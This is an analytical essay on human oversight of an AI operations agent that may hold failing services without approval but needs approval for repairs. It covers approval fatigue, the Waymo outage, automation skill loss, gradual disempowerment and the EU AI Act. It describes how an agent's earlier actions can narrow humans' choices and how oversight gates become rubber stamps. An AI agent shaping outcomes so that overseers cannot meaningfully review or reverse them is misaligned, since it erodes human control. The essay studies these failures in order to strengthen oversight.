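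The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system must understand what it can do and know that others may rightly hold him responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without anyone intending harm. A weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will use it properly, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In the checkout case, the vendor's developers may know that the agent misjudges spare capacity, and the on-call engineer may know that he will have to explain the outage, but no one person knows both.

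Tracking and tracing don't require a person to approve each action as it happens. The people who wrote the list of holding moves may well be in control of a drain the agent performs months later. This is the best philosophical support for letting the agent hold the system without asking. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also warn that following an approved procedure isn't enough if the person following it doesn't understand the system in practice. A team that copied its list from a vendor's template and never rehearsed the moves would fail the tracing condition.

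Control in this sense doesn't guarantee a good outcome. People were fully in charge of the kill switch at Cloudflare. Control means that someone can see that a system is going wrong, change it and answer for it, which requires more than formal authority. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) argues that a person's authority shouldn't exceed their ability, and that their responsibility shouldn't exceed their authority. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. Without it, the paper says, the person is only a scapegoat when things go wrong. One of its examples is a manager who has the final word on hiring but only approves the software's recommendations.

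*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a similar list: power to affect the outcome, knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. The last two are easy to overlook. An engineer who has been awake for 20 hours may have the power and the knowledge but be too tired to use them.

For an on-call engineer, the practical needs come down to four.

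| Need | What the checkout's engineer must have | What can take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A list of the holds in force, the reason for each, and what the service looked like before them | The hold hides the symptoms |
| Time | Long enough to question the proposed repair | A queue of other requests |
| Skill | Recent practice in diagnosing and repairing the service | Months of only approving |
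| Power to reverse | The ability to release any hold himself, in one step | Too little spare capacity to change anything safely |

### The time that a hold buys

Holds can give engineers more control by giving them more time. A hold cuts the shop's cost for each minute the engineer spends thinking from $1,000 to $400.

Suppose he wants ten more minutes to check the proposed repair. The agent is 60% sure of its diagnosis, so four in ten such repairs would be wrong, and each wrong repair costs $60,000. Each percentage point he adds to his chance of catching a wrong repair saves $240 on average. The delay costs money only in the six cases in ten where the repair is right, so it costs $2,400 on average with a hold in force and $6,000 without. The extra ten minutes are worthwhile if they raise his chance of catching a mistake by more than 10 percentage points with a hold, or more than 25 without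 one.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest something similar for self-driving cars supervised by a person. If the driver's attention lapses, the car could move to a fallback state or draw him back to the task, which restores his ability to act on his responsibility. A good hold restores the same ability to an engineer who was asleep when the failure began.

Airliners have long worked this way. When two planes are on a collision course, pilots follow the automatic avoidance system by default because there is no time to deliberate, but they can override it. On van den Hoven's account, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on, a pilot must check beforehand that the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible if the system later prevents him from doing it. The designers must make that check possible. Similarly, an on-call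 engineer would need to read the list of holds before his shift and know how to release each one.

The policy also saves the engineer's attention for decisions that need it. In the Sunday example, the agent asked for four holds, and the gateway passed only one to a person. If every change had needed approval, the engineer would have had to review all four requests before the repair.

### The state the engineer inherits

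A veto over repairs gives humans less control than it seems to, because the agent's earlier actions have already shaped the choice. The engineer who joins at 3:20 finds nine replicas running at 93% of capacity. He can't take a healthy one out of service to compare it with a faulty one, and restarting any of them is risky. The three suspect replicas get no customer traffic, so they produce no new errors for him to study. The quickest way out of this situation is the rollback the agent is proposing.

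In an experiment with a simulated drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that people who oversaw the system without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash than people who had a choice. An engineer with only one realistic repair to approve may feel the same way. If he doesn't feel that the decision was his, he has less reason to examine the repair, and afterwards nobody may feel responsible for it.

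In an old philosophical puzzle, a captain tells a visitor named Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, and says he will shoot them all if Jim refuses. One answer, cited by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, is that responsibility traces back to the captain because he arranged the choice. An AI agent can't be responsible in that way, so the people who decided which holds it may use should share responsibility for the options it leaves the humans who approve repairs.

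Having no hold, though, would narrow the engineer's choices more than a drain does, because he would inherit a service that has been losing orders for 20 minutes and perhaps a bad configuration on all twelve replicas. A better test of a hold is how many options it leaves open compared with other holds. The agent could keep sending 1% of the traffic to one of the drained replicas, for example. About 2.7 requests a second would fail, at a cost of $40 a minute, and the engineer could watch the fault as it happens. The agent could also report which other holds it considered and why it rejected them.

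Holds can also make the repair seem less urgent. When a failure costs $1,000 a minute, people get out of bed and managers ask for news. If the push caused the failure, the drain ends all the errors and the shop pays only $100 a minute for the hold. Nobody gets called about that, but it adds up to $144,000 a day. By then the engineers are probably working on a newer incident with visible errors, and the checkout's fault has become one more that is held but not repaired.

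The claim that humans control the repairs is weaker when a team never gets around to approving any, because the service then stays in whatever state the agent left it. The humans can still reject changes, but the agent has decided how the service runs. Setting a repair deadline when the hold begins would at least force somebody to decide whether to keep the hold.

### When approval becomes routine

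The policy's other safeguard is the engineer's judgement about each repair, but the best published figures on approvals are discouraging. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, can ask permission before it runs a command on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts.

That number alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. So Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the tool on a practice project. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since most testers missed the danger even when they were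 fresh.

An automated check blocked 89.0% of the same dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the check had allowed, so adding human review to the check would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

At these rates, the approval gate for the checkout would cost more than it saved. With a hold in force, waiting for approval costs $8,000 when the repair is right, or $4,800 on average at 60% confidence. An engineer who caught every wrong repair would save $24,000 on average. The gate therefore pays for itself only if the engineer catches more than one in five wrong repairs, and the testers caught a smaller share than that even at the start of their sessions.

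There are good reasons to expect an on-call engineer to do better. The testers weren't working on their own code, and a bad command would not have harmed them. Anthropic says programmers make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day in response to its prompts, while an engineer under the hold/repair policy might see one proposed repair a night. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was announcing a mode that replaces most prompts with the automated check. Even so, it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. No comparable figure seems to exist for engineers who approve repairs to live services.

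What the person is asked to judge also seems to matter. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. They may reject plans as a matter of taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes, but it does suggest that they read the plans. Papapanagiotou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about code at Google. They expect line-by-line review to lead to tired reviewers and rubber-stamping as the amount of code grows, and they want people to review designs, intent and policies instead. For the checkout, the engineer would approve a short plan that gives the evidence for the diagnosis, what the repair will change and how to undo it. If the prompt shows him only the rollback command, he is likely to approve it by reflex.

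People also remove approval steps that annoy them. Among Claude Code's command-line users, 62% have at some point switched to a mode that skips permission prompts or told the tool to stop asking about commands of a certain kind, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin in the mode that skips prompts. A company can stop its engineers from changing the operations agent's settings, but engineers annoyed by approval requests will still press for looser settings.

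### Waymo's cars at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the city, programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car also asks a remote employee to confirm that it may proceed and waits for an answer. The employee doesn't take control of the car (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

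At first this worked. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number and the staff fell behind, according to the company's filing with California's transport regulator (Waymo, 2026). Some cars waited at intersections for confirmation. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of an intersection, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

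Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of Waymo's cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Waymo notes that not all of these stops happened at dark signals, since heavy traffic and other drivers also held cars up. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its account of a March 2026 hearing, but this must be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

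The waiting affected other people, according to the city's records. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked him to get the cars off the road. Reports were most frequent between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, because ending new trips didn't move the cars already in the way.

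A Waymo car that stops and requests approval is following something close to the hold/repair policy, because it may stop without permission but needs a person's approval to continue. Each stop was cautious, and a single one would have done little harm. The trouble arose because a power cut made many cars send requests at the same time, when there were only enough staff for an ordinary day.

The parallel is imperfect, because a stopped car blocks everyone behind it and a frozen push doesn't, and because the staff were confirming an ordinary manoeuvre rather than approving a repair. Still, Smith, a law scholar who studies automated driving, raises an objection in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that applies to both. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition of a safe fallback state needs a minimum standard, because a car that pauses in a lane of moving traffic may not be safe there.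 By the same reasoning, an agent's list should include a holding move only if it stays tolerable when nobody answers for hours.

Waymo responded by making its cars less reliant on staff. It gave them information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively", and explained that the confirmation checks dated from its early, more cautious days. It also set up an alert for sudden rises in requests so that it can act sooner next time.

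This may well be the right decision. The cars had a long record of crossing dark signals safely, and human drivers cross them without asking anyone for approval. But outsiders can't tell whether more staff would have solved the problem, because Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote workers it has per car or when it would add capacity. A company whose engineers fall behind on approvals will face the same choice. Letting the agent make repairs on its own is the cheapest way to shorten the queue, and a company can do that without ever deciding that the agent's repairs are good enough.

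### Sixty holds and two engineers

Suppose a payment provider slows down and the agents of 60 services each put a hold in place within a few minutes. Two engineers are on duty, and each needs ten minutes to review and release a hold. They release the last hold after five hours, and the average hold lasts 155 minutes.

If the provider recovered at once and every hold cost $100 a minute, the wait cost $930,000, compared with $120,000 if each hold had lasted 20 minutes.

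The queue is also a problem on ordinary days. If a company's agents make 1,000 holds a week, reviewing them takes 167 hours, or about 10 minutes each. That would occupy one engineer around the clock, or about four people working normal hours, not counting the time spent on repairs.

The company could shorten the queue in several ways, and each affects control differently. If the engineers spend one minute on each hold, they finish in half an hour, but they can't learn much about a service in a minute. Automatic expiry empties the queue without them, but then software decides both when a hold starts and when it ends. Calling in 18 more engineers would also clear the queue in half an hour, but only if 18 people who know these services are awake and nearby.

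A better remedy is to review the common cause once. If all 60 holds trace to the payment provider, one engineer can check the provider and release all the holds, a few at a time. Waymo did this when it told its cars about the power cut, so that each car no longer had to ask. This works only if a person or program notices that the 60 requests have the same cause.

The order of review matters too. Suppose 10 of the 60 holds cost $1,000 a minute and the rest $100. If the engineers take them in random order, the total cost averages about $2.3 million. If they start with the expensive ones, it is $1.2 million. Smith speculates that poor handling of requests may have made Waymo's delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have, and points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so particular cars had to move first. Services depend on each other in a similar way, so if an engineer releases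 the checkout before the payment service it relies on, the agent may put the checkout straight back on hold.

### Keeping the skill to take over

Even an engineer with time and information needs to know how to repair the service. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft, explains why automation makes that knowledge harder to keep. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the rest, which tend to be the difficult ones. People who only monitor a machine lose the skill of running it by hand, but they have to take over when something unusual has happened and the job demands more skill than before. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, the kind that rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

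Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) tested part of this question by combining the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation improved routine performance and usually reduced people's workload. When the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well. The harm was most likely once the automation went beyond helping people interpret information to choosing actions for them.

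Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google disagree, writing that as AI takes over low-level mitigation, it is counterproductive to "artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills". They want engineers instead to set limits on agents, choose the examples used to test them and oversee how they behave.

This is partly persuasive. An engineer doesn't need to type drain commands quickly if a tested tool does it better, and Bainbridge wasn't arguing for keeping every manual task. But Google's design still sends people the cases she worried about. AI Operator hands an incident to an engineer when it can't find the cause or when the situation lies outside its safe limits. An engineer who has spent two years writing rules for agents would have little recent practice with those incidents. Google's engineers can also press a button that pauses every agent, and then somebody has to drain sites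 without an agent's help. Papapanagiotou and colleagues offer no evidence that engineers who stop handling routine incidents stay good at the hard ones.

Under the hold/repair policy, engineers keep making repair decisions but stop practising holds, which they need to do themselves when the agent is unavailable. If the agent proposes each repair, it is already choosing the action, and Onnasch and colleagues found that automation is most likely to harm human performance once it moves from analysing information to selecting actions. It would be safer for the agent to gather the evidence and show its proposal only after the engineer has named a repair.

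That arrangement gives up some speed, though perhaps less than expected. At Google, the average time to mitigate an incident fell by roughly 44% for incidents covered by dashboards that assemble the evidence and leave the decision to people. This is Google's own figure, and some of the gain may come from the dashboards also letting engineers launch remedies directly. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. An operations team could similarly handle one minor incident a week without the agent.

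### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger loss of control. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people's work and participation. As AI replaces more of that work and participation, human influence could shrink gradually, without any AI system seizing power. Competition would speed this up, because an institution that keeps people in slow roles tends to lose to one that doesn't.

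The stakes are much smaller for a shop's on-call rota, and the shop can withdraw the agent's permissions in an afternoon. The argument is also theoretical and concerns whole societies, so it provides no evidence about operations agents. But a small version of the same process could happen inside a company. Dropping the approval gate isn't yet worthwhile at the checkout's prices, but it would be if more than 88% of the agent's diagnoses were right. Dropping it then would be reasonable, but harder to reverse later, because by then the engineers might no longer be able to repair the service themselves, and the company might have let some of them go.

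### What European law asks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and bring the system to a safe stop. Article 26 adds that an organisation using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

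These demands match the on-call engineer's needs fairly closely. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action (it comes closest for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match), so an agent that holds a failing system without approval could comply. The duty to halt in a safe state would need some thought, because an operations agent's drains and freezes stay in force after the agent is stopped.

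Most operations agents probably fall outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to the Act's introductory text, a safety component protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or people's health and safety and their property. Fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres are one example, but components used only for cybersecurity don't count. An agent that looks after a shop's checkout isn't on the list, though one that controls the cooling in a cloud provider's buildings might be. An agent that moves customers' traffic between those buildings is harder to classify, but it seems to protect the service more than the buildings.

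The duties for these listed uses don't apply until 2 December 2027. The Act originally set them for 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. For AI inside products that EU law already regulates, such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028.

### What an organisation could track

A company can find out whether its engineers are still in charge without a law requiring it to, because most of the evidence is in logs that the gateway could keep anyway.

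| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to release, for the typical hold and the slowest 1% | Holds that nobody owns | A quick release may only mean that the hold expired |
| Share of holds with no repair after a week | Holds that have replaced repairs | Some faults aren't worth repairing |
| Share of repairs approved unchanged, beside the share that worked | Approval by reflex | A very good agent also gets nearly everything approved |
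| Share of planted wrong repairs that engineers catch | Whether they read what they approve | Engineers may learn to spot the plants |
| Longest queue for review, and the longest wait in it | Too few people when many agents hold at once | Quiet months hide it |
| Time to repair in drills without the agent | Loss of skill | Drills are easier than real failures |

The share of repairs approved unchanged is the easiest measure to collect but also the easiest to misread. If 90 of the agent's last 100 proposed repairs were right and the engineers approved 97, they caught at most three of the ten wrong ones. When the approval rate is higher than the agent's success rate, mistakes are getting through. When it is lower, the engineers are refusing some good repairs, which takes extra time but at least suggests that they are thinking.

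A company could directly measure whether engineers catch mistakes by copying Anthropic's experiment. In practice incidents, it would replace the agent's proposal with a plainly wrong repair, without running it, and record whether the engineer rejects it. Twenty such tests a year are enough to be useful. If the engineers catch 15, their true catch rate is very probably between 50% and 90%, well above the 20% at which the checkout's approval gate becomes worthwhile.

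Somebody also has to act on the results. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend that companies log the human decisions behind a system, so that anyone can trace what it did back to a person who understood the consequences. For the checkout, the log would name the engineer who added draining to the agent's list and the date he last rehearsed a drain. If his team's drains typically last four hours, he should be able to take draining off the list until the team has enough people to review each one.
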